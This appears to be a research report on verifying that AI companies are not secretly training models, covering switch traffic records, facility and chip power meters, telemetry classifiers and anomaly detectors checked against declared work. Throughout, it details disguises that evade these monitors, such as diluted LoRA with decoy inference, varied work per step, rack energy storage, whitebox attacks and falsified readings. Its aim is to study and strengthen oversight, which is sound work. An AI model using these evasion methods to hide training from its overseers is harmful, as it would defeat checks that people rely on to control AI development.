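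Comparable measurements of serving are harder to find. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) compared parallelism methods on models with up to 13 billion weights, far smaller than production systems, and found the most traffic with tensor parallelism and the least with pipeline parallelism. Microsoft and Moonshot have released records of real requests, but *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, says that neither set includes detailed timings of transfers between machines. Without such data, nobody outside the large operators can estimate how often a given traffic threshold would misclassify serving as training.

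### Reading the traffic inside a company

An AI company can't limit a network to 1 MB per second if it also uses that network for legitimate training. But its switches can record which machines exchanged data, when and how much, and the company can compare those records with the job each machine was supposed to be running.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does much of this, although they built it to find slow network links. It runs on a commercial training platform whose operator cannot see inside customers' jobs. The tool takes one minute of records and groups any two chips that exchanged data. It then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers, because the switches don't carry traffic inside a server. On a cluster of 2,880 chips, it found 19 training jobs, and the teams running them confirmed the result.

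Next, the tool works out what each pair of chips is exchanging. It finds the boundaries between training steps from the pauses in the traffic. Within a step, pipeline transfers between two chips all have the same size, while gradient synchronisation produces larger flows of varying sizes. In five jobs of 1,024 chips each, this rule alone classified 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of data. The tool then raised this to 100% by using the fact that chips synchronising gradients form closed groups. In another job of that size, its reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

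Every job in these tests was a training job, and nobody was trying to hide one. The tests therefore show that a checker can learn the extent and structure of a training run from switch records, but not how often the tool would mistake serving for training. Konishi and colleagues had less success with simpler data. Their switch counters gave only the total for all jobs in a section of the network, so a second job on the same switches inflated the reading for the one they were studying. A company would need records of individual flows to avoid this problem.

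With records of network traffic, a checker could test whether work logged as inference is actually training by looking at which copies of the model exchange data. If 100,000 chips were generating synthetic data, they would form hundreds of separate groups, each large enough to run one copy. In an ordinary training run, gradient synchronisation would join all the chips into one group within seconds. The amount of data in each synchronisation would also give a rough idea of the model's size.

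Customer serving would produce less regular traffic than data generation, because KV caches pass between groups of machines. The routes these caches take change with demand, whereas machines in a training job exchange data with the same partners throughout. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes systems that send each cache to whichever machine has capacity. In data from Alibaba, the least busy machine in a group changed between consecutive five-minute windows 42% of the time. A fixed set of machines exchanging equal amounts of data in both directions at regular intervals would be hard to explain as customer traffic.

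Low-communication training would weaken this test. One minute of records would usually miss an exchange that occurs every 38 minutes. A full day of records would contain it, but by then shared storage and KV caches moving between serving groups might have linked many of those groups too. The volume of traffic wouldn't stand out either. For the 671-billion-weight model, an exchange every 500 ten-second steps averages about 0.5 GB per second for each copy, which is within the range that Moonshot measured for a single eight-chip server processing prompts.

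Each group would still train in the ordinary way between exchanges. If a group occupied many servers, its gradients would cross the company's switches at every step, and a tool like Jiang and colleagues' could detect them. An outside inspector who measured only the traffic between groups would miss this. If each group fitted inside one server or one tightly connected rack, the traffic would not be visible at the switches either. The inspector would then need counters from the chips' own links, such as those Konishi and colleagues collected, and those readings come from the machines under suspicion.

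Network records are less useful for checking an entry for research experiments, because experiments also synchronise gradients. The records could still show that jobs recorded as separate experiments were exchanging gradients and so belonged to one run. Traffic would not reliably reveal LoRA training either, because a billion added weights produce 2 GB of gradients per step, compared with 2 TB when training a full trillion-parameter model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not resolve the case of LoRA or that of reinforcement learning, in which most of the computing is inference.

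## The rhythm of training in power draw

A meter clamped around a supply cable can measure a machine's power draw without relying on software its operators control. The pattern of power over time is more useful than the level for identifying a large training run, because the chips in such a run start and stop computing together. The level reveals little, since a busy chip can draw close to its maximum in either training or inference.

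### Why training power rises and falls

At every step of an ordinary training run, the copies of the model compute their gradients and then wait while the network combines them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power measurements from racks of H100s during a large training job. A chip draws close to its rated maximum while it computes, but its power can fall almost to the idle level during gradient synchronisation, when its arithmetic units have little to do. Developers overlap communication with computing where they can, but most runs still pause at the end of each step. In the measured job, most of the fluctuation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

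These swings add up because they happen at the same moment. If 10,000 synchronised chips each drop by 250 watts, the total drops by 2.5 megawatts. If they fluctuated independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by about 25 kilowatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that a chip's power falls by about 30% during synchronisation, from a peak of 850 watts. With that drop, the power draw of a run on 100,000 chips would swing by about 25 megawatts, roughly once a second. Choukse and colleagues say that swings can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

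Nothing imposes such a rhythm on customer serving. A serving system adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Prompts arrive at irregular times, and each one briefly raises the power draw. Separate copies of the model also don't need to synchronise with one another. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not produce patterns like those of training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) says only that inference may involve fewer synchronised servers and so cause smaller fluctuations. Nvidia says that inference creates large swings too. But a detector can look for regular swings rather than large ones, so large irregular swings need not be mistaken for training.

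### A probe on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for signs of training in the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200. They put a Rogowski coil, which senses a wire's magnetic field, around the chip's power cables. They took 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings.

They made 930 ordinary recordings, including 510 of training and 170 of inference, using 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The other 250 were of non-AI work, such as sorting and signal processing, or of the chip sitting idle. A classifier then labeled each recording as training, inference or neither, using 30 features that mostly measured how the fluctuations were spread across frequencies. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its own training data. Guessing "training" every time would have scored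 55%. The very fast readings were unnecessary, because the classifier was still about 95% accurate with 256 times fewer.

The clearest sign of training was the optimiser step. The forward and backward passes are heavy arithmetic, whereas the optimiser step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the power briefly dips. This dip is separate from the pause for synchronisation, which only happens when several chips train together.

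Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four classes of disguise. They tested a basic detector, trained only on the ordinary recordings, and a hardened one, which was also trained on three of the classes and tested on the fourth. The detection rates below are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Basic detector | Hardened detector | Loss of training speed |
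|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | None |
| Splitting up the optimiser step | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the chip | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The three disguises that still train every weight would stretch the 29-day run on 100,000 chips to between 40 and 66 days, and the hardened detector would still catch nearly all of the training. Diluted LoRA, the last row of the table, is harder to detect because the optimiser step occupies only about 1% of the recording and so barely changes features averaged over five seconds.

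Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that finds the deepest dip lasting about 20 milliseconds and checks its frequencies, to avoid confusing it with an idle moment. With this rule, the hardened detector caught diluted LoRA at least 98% of the time. However, they designed the rule after studying that disguise, so the figure doesn't show how well the detector would do against an unfamiliar one. On recordings they had not used to set its threshold, the rule also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the basic detector and 2.5 for the hardened one. The 2.5-point increase would mean 2,500 more false alarms for every 100,000 chips tested, so a checker would need repeated recordings before acting on a result.

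It is uncertain how well these results carry over to a frontier run. All the recordings came from one chip, and every model was small enough to train on it. In a trillion-parameter run divided among 1,024 chips, each chip would update only about a billion weights, which would probably make the dip shorter. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimiser step. If these steps came ten seconds apart, about half of five-second recordings would contain none, though longer recordings would solve that.

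A more basic problem is that the inference recordings show models processing prompts but never generating text. Text generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth, as the optimiser step does, so it might be harder than prompt processing to tell apart from training. A checker could reduce this problem by comparing each chip's current with recordings of its declared work, as Kimpson (2026) did in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

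### A meter for a whole facility

Installing and guarding a probe on every chip would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect inspectors to get access only to the power supply of a rack or a whole facility, so they asked whether a single meter there could detect training.

Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility. In each simulation, one main job takes 90% of the peak AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the main job as training or inference. The simulated training follows a model that Ko and Zhu built from published measurements to study the stability of power grids. For inference, Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model, which they have not checked against real readings.

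Real training steps vary in length, which makes their rhythm harder to detect than a perfectly steady one. A step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. In the simulations, a standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose frequency drifted moderately.

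Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following drifting tones in sonar recordings. Their tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long. In every frame, it measures the strength of the fluctuations in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It divides each band's strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm, which gives the band's contrast. A band of median strength has a contrast of 0, and one about 2.7 times as strong has a contrast of 1.

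The tracker then considers every path that passes through one band in each frame, and gives the recording the score of the best path:

*V* = max (*C* − *M*) / *N*

Here *C* is the total contrast along the path, *M* is the total number of bands the path moves up or down, and *N* is the number of frames. A drifting training rhythm scores well because the path can follow it, losing one point for each band it crosses but gaining high contrast in every frame. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but they appear in unrelated bands from one frame to the next, so a path must either miss most of them or lose many points by jumping between them. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

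At a threshold giving a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. These rates apply to single five-minute recordings. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a facility doing only permitted work would produce about three false alarms a day unless the checker combined the results.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second largely cancels out a rhythm of about one cycle per second, and detection fell to 32%. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

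Ordinary data-centre records don't meet this standard. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), written by a large operator's engineers, describes power supplies that measure each rack every 100 milliseconds but then average the readings over one second. The monitoring system logs the result only every few seconds. The sensors are fast enough to record the rhythm, but the processing removes it. A company that wanted to use this method would have to save the faster readings or install separate meters.

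The tracker also searches only for steps lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, whereas Choukse and colleagues report that the cycle can take tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Some of the largest runs might therefore fall outside this range. A checker could look for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

### The price of an irregular rhythm

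Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. Some made the timing of steps irregular, while others changed the frequency, smoothed the rise and fall or mixed the run with other work. At 43 of the settings, the tracker detected the run in at least 95% of recordings. Two of the exceptions involved irregular idle time between steps, which hid the run in at most 24% of recordings and made training take about 2.6 times as long.

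Large variations in the amount of work per step were more effective. They hid the training in 55% of five-minute recordings without slowing the machines, and a second version hid it in 73%. The researchers then simulated 200 day-long runs with each version. They compared each five-minute score with 5,000 scores from simulated permitted work and converted it to a factor, with more unusual scores giving larger factors. The test multiplied these factors and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. The researchers chose this threshold to aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, and the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work.

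Under the first version, the test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six. Under the second version, the strongest disguise in the study, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The test would not have caught most of the rest with more time, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence didn't grow on average.

Varying the work in this way keeps the machines busy but makes their work less useful for training. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra compute this required for a language model with 30 million weights. With the strongest disguise, the model needed 93% more compute to reach the same error on its training task, or 81% more after they tuned the settings. The first version needed 267% more, although a standard formula had predicted only 163%. If the 93% held at frontier scale, the 29-day run would take about 56 days and cost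 about $270 million instead of $140 million, a large increase but perhaps not a prohibitive one for a leading AI company.

Results from a model with 30 million weights are poor evidence for one with a trillion, and the overhead at that scale could be higher or lower. The study also tested each disguise separately, so it doesn't show how well a combination would work or how much overhead it would add.

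### Whose rhythm is it?

A regular rhythm in power draw doesn't prove that a model is being trained. Kimpson and colleagues tested several classifiers on simulated loads that had training-like cycles but were not training, including inference requests sent at regular intervals and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller. The classifiers labelled these loads as training at least 97% of the time. Bulk evaluation can produce a similar rhythm. Some of these false alarms would be predictable, so a checker could keep a list of the rhythms that a building's equipment normally produces. But someone who knew the list could time a training run to match one of them.

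Inside an AI company, one meter for a whole site would also detect legitimate training runs, and the tracker can't determine which project a rhythm belongs to. It also doesn't measure how much work the run has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses total energy to put an upper bound on this amount, but the bound is loose when an operator is trying to evade it.

It is also unclear how well the tracker would detect a run that used only a small part of a facility. In one set of simulations, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the load to as little as 20%, and the tracker still flagged every recording. But they gave the freed power to other training jobs, which have their own rhythms that the tracker could have detected instead. In a separate test, their classifiers detected a run that shared the load equally with unrelated work.

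A company could avoid part of this problem by placing meters on individual rows or racks. It knows which machines its records assign to customer serving, and a steady rhythm in their power draw would need an explanation. If several supposedly separate experiments sped up and slowed down together, they would probably belong to one run. None of these studies tested that comparison.

### Smoothing equipment already in data centres

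An operator with nothing to hide may still install equipment that weakens the rhythm a tracker looks for. Repeated swings in power draw can match the natural frequencies of turbine shafts or long transmission lines and damage equipment. In January 2019, according to Choukse and colleagues, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation with a source of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. Large training runs could produce bigger swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes how some grid connection rules now limit how much a data centre's demand may oscillate.

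One way to smooth the power draw is to run throwaway computation during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* describes software that can draw up to 800 watts per chip this way while slowing training by less than 3%. The paper reports that the software completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a region-scale cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that reacts within about five milliseconds.

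Another method keeps a chip's power from falling below a set minimum while the chip is working. On Nvidia's GB200, the minimum can be at most 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by about 20% of the rating. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% increased energy use by 10.5%.

These results don't show that smoothing would defeat the tracker. Operators want the swings to be small enough for the grid, but the tracker can detect even a faint rhythm if it persists. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated filling in the pauses to various degrees, the tracker still detected every run. However, they had no smoothed power data from a real cluster, and the operators don't report checking for a remaining rhythm.

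Energy storage is a more serious obstacle. Capacitors in the rack charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute, so the power entering the rack stays nearly level. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that, in a test on a rack training a language model, power supplies with 65 joules of storage per chip largely eliminated the variations in the power entering the rack. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, due to ship in the second half of 2026, have 400 joules per chip. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that smooths a rack's power without changing the training software.

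For a rough comparison with the simulated rhythm, suppose a chip draws 1,200 watts for 0.7 seconds and 30% less for the next 0.3. To keep the supply level, the store must provide 108 watts during the computing phase, or about 76 joules per step. That is slightly more than the 65 joules in the GB300 racks, while 400 joules would cover a step of about five seconds. Deeper drops in power would require more storage, as would energy losses. Even so, standard racks now hold enough energy to flatten much of the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues simulated. They did not model a store large enough to remove it entirely, and they acknowledge that such a store would defeat their meter.

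Longer pauses are harder to smooth out. Uptime Institute says power drops steeply when a large cluster saves a checkpoint and rises sharply tens of seconds later. If a chip's draw fell 30% below 1,200 watts for 20 seconds, filling the gap would take about 7,200 joules, 18 times what a Vera Rubin rack stores per chip. But Nvidia's GB300 racks can make idle chips burn power until work resumes, which could hide these pauses too.

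A checker can get around rack storage by measuring power closer to the chips, because in Nvidia's design the fluctuations continue inside the rack, between the power supplies and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of training. The chips in Vera Rubin racks already monitor the capacitors' charge, so this data may be available without new meters, but it would come from the machines under suspicion.

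Measuring closer to the chip doesn't help when the chip smooths its own power draw. Filler computing and minimum power levels change the current in the chip's cables, where Gargiulo and Kulp placed their probe. They tested neither method, but filler computing might hide the brief dip in power during the optimiser step.

A company can, however, find out where smoothing is switched on. The software in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* runs when a job sets a single option. The GB200's smoothing feature wears out, and the GB200 records how much it has been used. Heavy use of smoothing on machines recorded as serving customers would be worth investigating, since operators introduced these features mainly to deal with training.

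## Classifiers that read chip telemetry

An accelerator continually measures its own power, temperature and memory use, and its owner can collect those readings without installing meters. One reading alone, such as memory in use, is easy to misinterpret, but a program might recognise training from how several readings change together. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published the most thorough test of this idea so far, in which they alternated between disguising training and trying to detect it.

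### From readings to a verdict

Their classifier uses nine readings, which it collects once a second:

- the share of time the chip is busy
- the share of time its memory is busy
- memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and of the memory
- data sent to and received from the rest of the server

Nvidia's standard management software has provided all nine on every chip generation since 2016, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. They contain nothing about the model's weights or its training data.

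The program cuts the readings into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, and turns each window into 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 describe each type of reading separately, using 13 statistics such as the average, the spread and the highest value. Another 15 measure repetition by comparing utilisation, memory and power with their values between 1 and 20 seconds earlier. The rest include how fast memory use is growing, how much of the window the chip spent idle and how much power it drew for its level of utilisation.

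A random forest then estimates the probability that the window shows training by combining the answers of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The software builds each tree from a random selection of labelled examples and considers only a dozen or so features for each question, so the trees make different mistakes. The checker decides how high the probability must be to raise an alarm. The forest was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a simpler method that only adds up weighted features.

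The version that Rahman and Tajdari would deploy first checks whether a window shows AI work at all, and then whether that work is training. The second step does not use the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which an operator could adjust to resemble another kind of work. Levels would be a poor guide even without such adjustments. The researchers measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, in 286 set-ups that did no training. In 101 of them (35%), it fell within the range for training. Processing a prompt matched training almost exactly, while generating text was limited by memory speed and looked quite different.

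### The corpus and the first results

The corpus contains 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were idle chips or other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Across nearly the whole corpus, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of non-training windows. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. Accuracy on undisguised work also stayed above 99% when the researchers left one of the nine chip models out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on that model.

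These figures come from runs the classifier had not seen, but it had usually seen other runs of the same workload. When the researchers instead held back an entire workload, accuracy averaged 97.6%. That test used only undisguised workloads.

The 3% false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. More than a third of the runs without training were not AI work, and an AI company runs little of that on its accelerators. If every false alarm came from inference, and runs were of similar length, the rate for inference alone would be about 4.7%. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised work. This is hard to reconcile with the 3% rate, since none of the permitted work was disguised. The 3% may belong to a classifier that had also learned from disguised training, and learning to catch training that resembles inference could have made it more likely to flag real inference.

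### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, the researchers designed new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then rebuilt it with examples of them. With those examples, it detected every disguise they tried 100% of the time. This is weak evidence that it would detect a real attempt to hide training, because whoever is hiding it may use a disguise that nobody has catalogued. The researchers therefore also tested the classifier on each class of disguise after building it with examples of everything except that class.

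| Round | Class of disguise | Detection with no disguised examples | Detection with examples of other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating utilisation | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Presenting training as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Disguises for training spread over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
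| 5 | Disguises by an attacker who has studied the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The attacker in round 5 could inspect the round 4 classifier and design disguises to defeat it. The most successful disguises reduced its detection rate to 6%. After the researchers rebuilt the classifier with other examples from round 5, it detected 87% of the training that adjusted all of a model's weights and 43% of the training that used LoRA. LoRA is mostly used to adapt existing models, so the 43% rate matters mostly for a secret project to improve one.

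The average detection rate for an unfamiliar disguise was 95.2% across the 18 classes from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two from round 5 included. But these averages weight every class equally, while someone hiding a run would choose the class most likely to work. The detection rate was below 90% for five of the 20 classes, and three of those require no knowledge of the classifier. One, which keeps the chip's utilisation low, was detected only 59% of the time.

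Such disguises also slow training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes them uneconomic at frontier scale, although they give no measured slowdowns. As a rough estimate, training would get about an eighth of the computing in the heaviest mixture of training and inference they tested, assuming batches of equal size. The 29-day run on 100,000 chips would then take more than seven months. Less computing is wasted if the company needed to do the inference anyway, but the run would still have to spread over nearly eight times as many chips to finish on schedule.

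Some disguises also leave signs that don't appear in the chip's own readings. The researchers plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and ran 49 of the workloads on it. During ordinary work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its AI chip reported. Four of the disguises raised the difference to 180 to 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy. A company could look for the same discrepancy by comparing chip readings with meters on its servers.

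### More detailed counters

Nvidia chips can also count operations and memory transfers for each kernel, the small program that carries out one stage of a calculation. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to check a model's size during inference. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, looks for a model smaller than the declared minimum that could have produced the same counts, and the declaration is accepted if there is none. A similar test checks a declared maximum, including when the operator has split the model's layers into smaller operations to make it look smaller. The tests cover versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on three kinds of chip.

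A company could use this method to check whether a chip recorded as serving a particular model is running one of the right size. Rahman and Tajdari report that the method identifies kinds of inference with 87 to 93% accuracy. It isn't designed to separate training from inference, so that figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of classifiers that are. Rahman and Tajdari also report that collecting the counters makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

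No company would accept that slowdown continuously, but it might accept brief samples. Examining one second's worth of work per hour would slow a chip by only 0.3 to 1.5%. But anyone running the job could tell when a sample was under way, because the work would suddenly take many times longer. The nine basic readings cause no such slowdown, which is a large part of their appeal for constant monitoring.

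### Three per cent of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company truthfully records 100,000 chips as doing inference. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would produce about 3,060 false reports of training in every 30-second window, or about 8.8 million a day. Much lower rates would still produce too many false alarms at this scale. Kimpson, using a probe outside the chip, had one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

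The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common training is among the chips tested. Judging by the published rates, slightly more than half of the windows in the corpus were training, and 97% of alarms were correct. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training, the classifier would flag about 989 of those and about 3,029 of the rest, so about three in four alarms would be false. This base-rate problem would be milder for a hidden frontier run, which would have to use many more machines. If 100,000 chips were training among a million that the company had recorded as inference, 78% of alarms would be correct.

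A checker can improve on this by combining results from several windows. Ten minutes of readings from one chip contain 20 separate windows, and the checker could raise an alarm only when the classifier flags at least ten of them. If errors in different windows were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be about one in ten billion, and the 100,000 chips together would produce one roughly every two years. Undisguised training would still trigger the alarm almost every time.

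The company knows which chips belong to which job, so it can also combine the classifier's verdicts across chips. A job on 1,000 chips produces 120,000 windows an hour, but these are not independent evidence, because the chips are running the same software, usually on the same model. If the classifier mistakes one chip's work for training, it will probably make the same mistake about the others for as long as the job lasts.

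A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If errors in any two windows of a job have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* windows are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

When *ρ* is 0, the errors are independent and the result is *n*. When *ρ* is positive, the result never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large *n* is. With a correlation of 0.1, the 120,000 windows provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

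In the extreme case, all the errors come from a few jobs. If the 100,000 chips are running 100 jobs of 1,000 chips each, and the classifier always misjudges three of those jobs and never the others, the false-alarm rate is still 3% per window. Combining verdicts clears 97 jobs within minutes, but the other three remain under suspicion however long the checker watches. This is still much better than 3,000 scattered alarms, because someone can investigate three jobs by hand. Bulk prompt processing is a likely source of this kind of error because its arithmetic intensity is close to that of training. Some data generation and evaluation jobs consist largely of bulk prompt processing.

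A disguised job can also escape detection if the classifier repeats the same error across its windows. If errors were independent, a detection rate of 43% per window would be enough, because the classifier would flag about 51 of the 120 windows in an hour, compared with about four for real inference. However, the 43% is an average over three variants of the LoRA disguise. If the classifier consistently missed one variant, more windows would not help. A company would therefore need to know how errors cluster within jobs, which the published averages don't show.

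### Does the defender have the advantage?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the defender, especially when training runs on several chips, but their experiments were very small. Their largest systems were single servers with eight chips, the models they trained had at most 70 billion weights, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. The whole corpus totals 117 chip-hours, which a run on 100,000 chips would use in about four seconds. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another study of patterns in telemetry, used only one chip.

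A frontier run lasts for weeks, so a checker has far more readings to combine. But features that cover a job's first 30 seconds would be of little use, because a month-long run repeats those seconds only when it restarts after a failure. Readings once a second may also be too sparse, since the power tracker that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested performed badly at that rate.

The permitted workloads also don't include a server answering many customers at once, which the researchers list as a gap. This is the most important gap for an AI company, because customer serving is an obvious false label for a hidden training run. The results don't show how often the classifier would flag ordinary serving, where the load changes and prompts vary in length. The study covers only Nvidia chips, but some large developers train on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

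The figure of at least 99.6% for multi-chip disguises is less impressive than it looks, because the four classes are two pairs of similar disguises, both pairs adapted from single-chip ones. Whenever the researchers held back one class, the classifier had still learned from a similar one. However, the classifier that had never seen any disguise detected at least 72% of the multi-chip training but missed some single-chip disguises altogether, which suggests that training on several chips is harder to hide. The researchers attribute this to the traffic between chips inside a server. None of the nine readings measures that traffic directly, so the classifier must have relied on its effects on other readings, and those effects may differ in a system with thousands of servers.

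After every round of the experiments, including the last, the researchers also gave the classifier labelled examples of the disguises that had just defeated it. A company would not get such examples from the people hiding a run, but it could keep the telemetry and test it again whenever someone discovers a new disguise. A disguise would then have to fool later classifiers as well as the one in use at the time. At two bytes per reading, the nine readings from 100,000 chips over 29 days would take up about 4.5 TB, much less than a single checkpoint of a large model.

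The classifier is unlikely to stay secret inside a company. Rahman and Tajdari treat an attacker who has studied the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to someone infiltrating a government agency and stealing it. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a reply to their paper, argues that a treaty should normally assume attackers have this knowledge, because both sides would have to inspect the classifier before agreeing to it. The same assumption seems right for a company whose executives are hiding a run, since they could ask the monitoring team for the code. The reply suggests making the method public but keeping the measurement times secret and random. It also argues that cost is unlikely to deter people with non-economic motives, who may be willing to pay more and wait longer.

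All the detection rates assume that the readings are genuine, which chips can't yet guarantee. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* says Rahman's next project adds external sensors because software on the server could feed the classifier false readings.

Rahman and Tajdari's most general argument for the defender is that training takes more energy than inference for the same amount of text, and no disguise can remove that difference. But to use it, a checker needs to know how much text the chips processed, which none of the nine readings shows.

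Energy is also an imprecise measure of computing. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format, the chip's voltage and where in memory the data sits, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured these effects on Nvidia A100s, assuming that the checker knows the declared work really ran. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of everything the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. A real schedule might not reach this upper limit, but one that the researchers constructed hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the checker could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the tightest restrictions studied were in place.

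## Checking machines against their declared work

A classifier trained on examples of hidden training may miss a disguise that was not among them. A checker can avoid this problem by starting from the company's own records. If the company has recorded that a chip is serving a particular model, the checker can measure how a chip behaves when serving that model and question any departure from it. The checker then doesn't have to predict disguises. Hiding a run also becomes harder, because the training has to resemble the specific job in the record, whereas a classifier can be fooled by training that merely looks like something else.

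### Learning what permitted work looks like

Kimpson tested this idea with a current probe on a power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The recordings total 23.4 hours, and all the AI jobs in them used one small language model with 168 million weights. Generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle counted as permitted work. The other recordings covered undisguised training, non-AI work and five classes of disguise, including training that alternated with inference and training that ran alongside it on the chip.

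The detector was an isolation forest, which scores each five-second window of current by how unusual it is. It repeatedly splits the reference data at random values of randomly chosen features, and a window unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits. Kimpson fitted the forest to permitted work only, then used a second set of recordings of permitted work to set the threshold at the score that 95% of their windows stayed below. In continuous monitoring, a new window started every second, and an alarm began when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows.

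The detector flagged every window in which training and inference shared the chip, and at least 99.9% of the training windows in each other class of disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson inserted training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

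The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip generated text for only 29 minutes of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms during those 29 minutes, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour, which would be some 600,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. The test day included no prompt processing.

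Ordinary classifiers also made errors on prompt processing. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two detectors from their published recordings and tried them on the new data. The hardened one flagged all the training that shared the chip with inference and never flagged text generation, but it also flagged every window of prompt processing as training. The basic one flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing but missed all of one of the three shared runs. Differences in equipment may explain some of these errors. Kimpson's own detector accepted 169 of 170 windows of prompt processing, but it had learned from those same windows.

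An alarm from this kind of detector means only that the chip is doing something other than its declared work. The detector flagged non-AI work almost constantly, and it flagged a training run that discarded every change to the weights. A treaty inspector would have to work out whether such an alarm pointed to a violation. In a company, the record is wrong whether or not the work is allowed, and the job's owner should be able to correct it. But if engineers often reassign machines without updating the records, the alarms this causes could outnumber the important ones.

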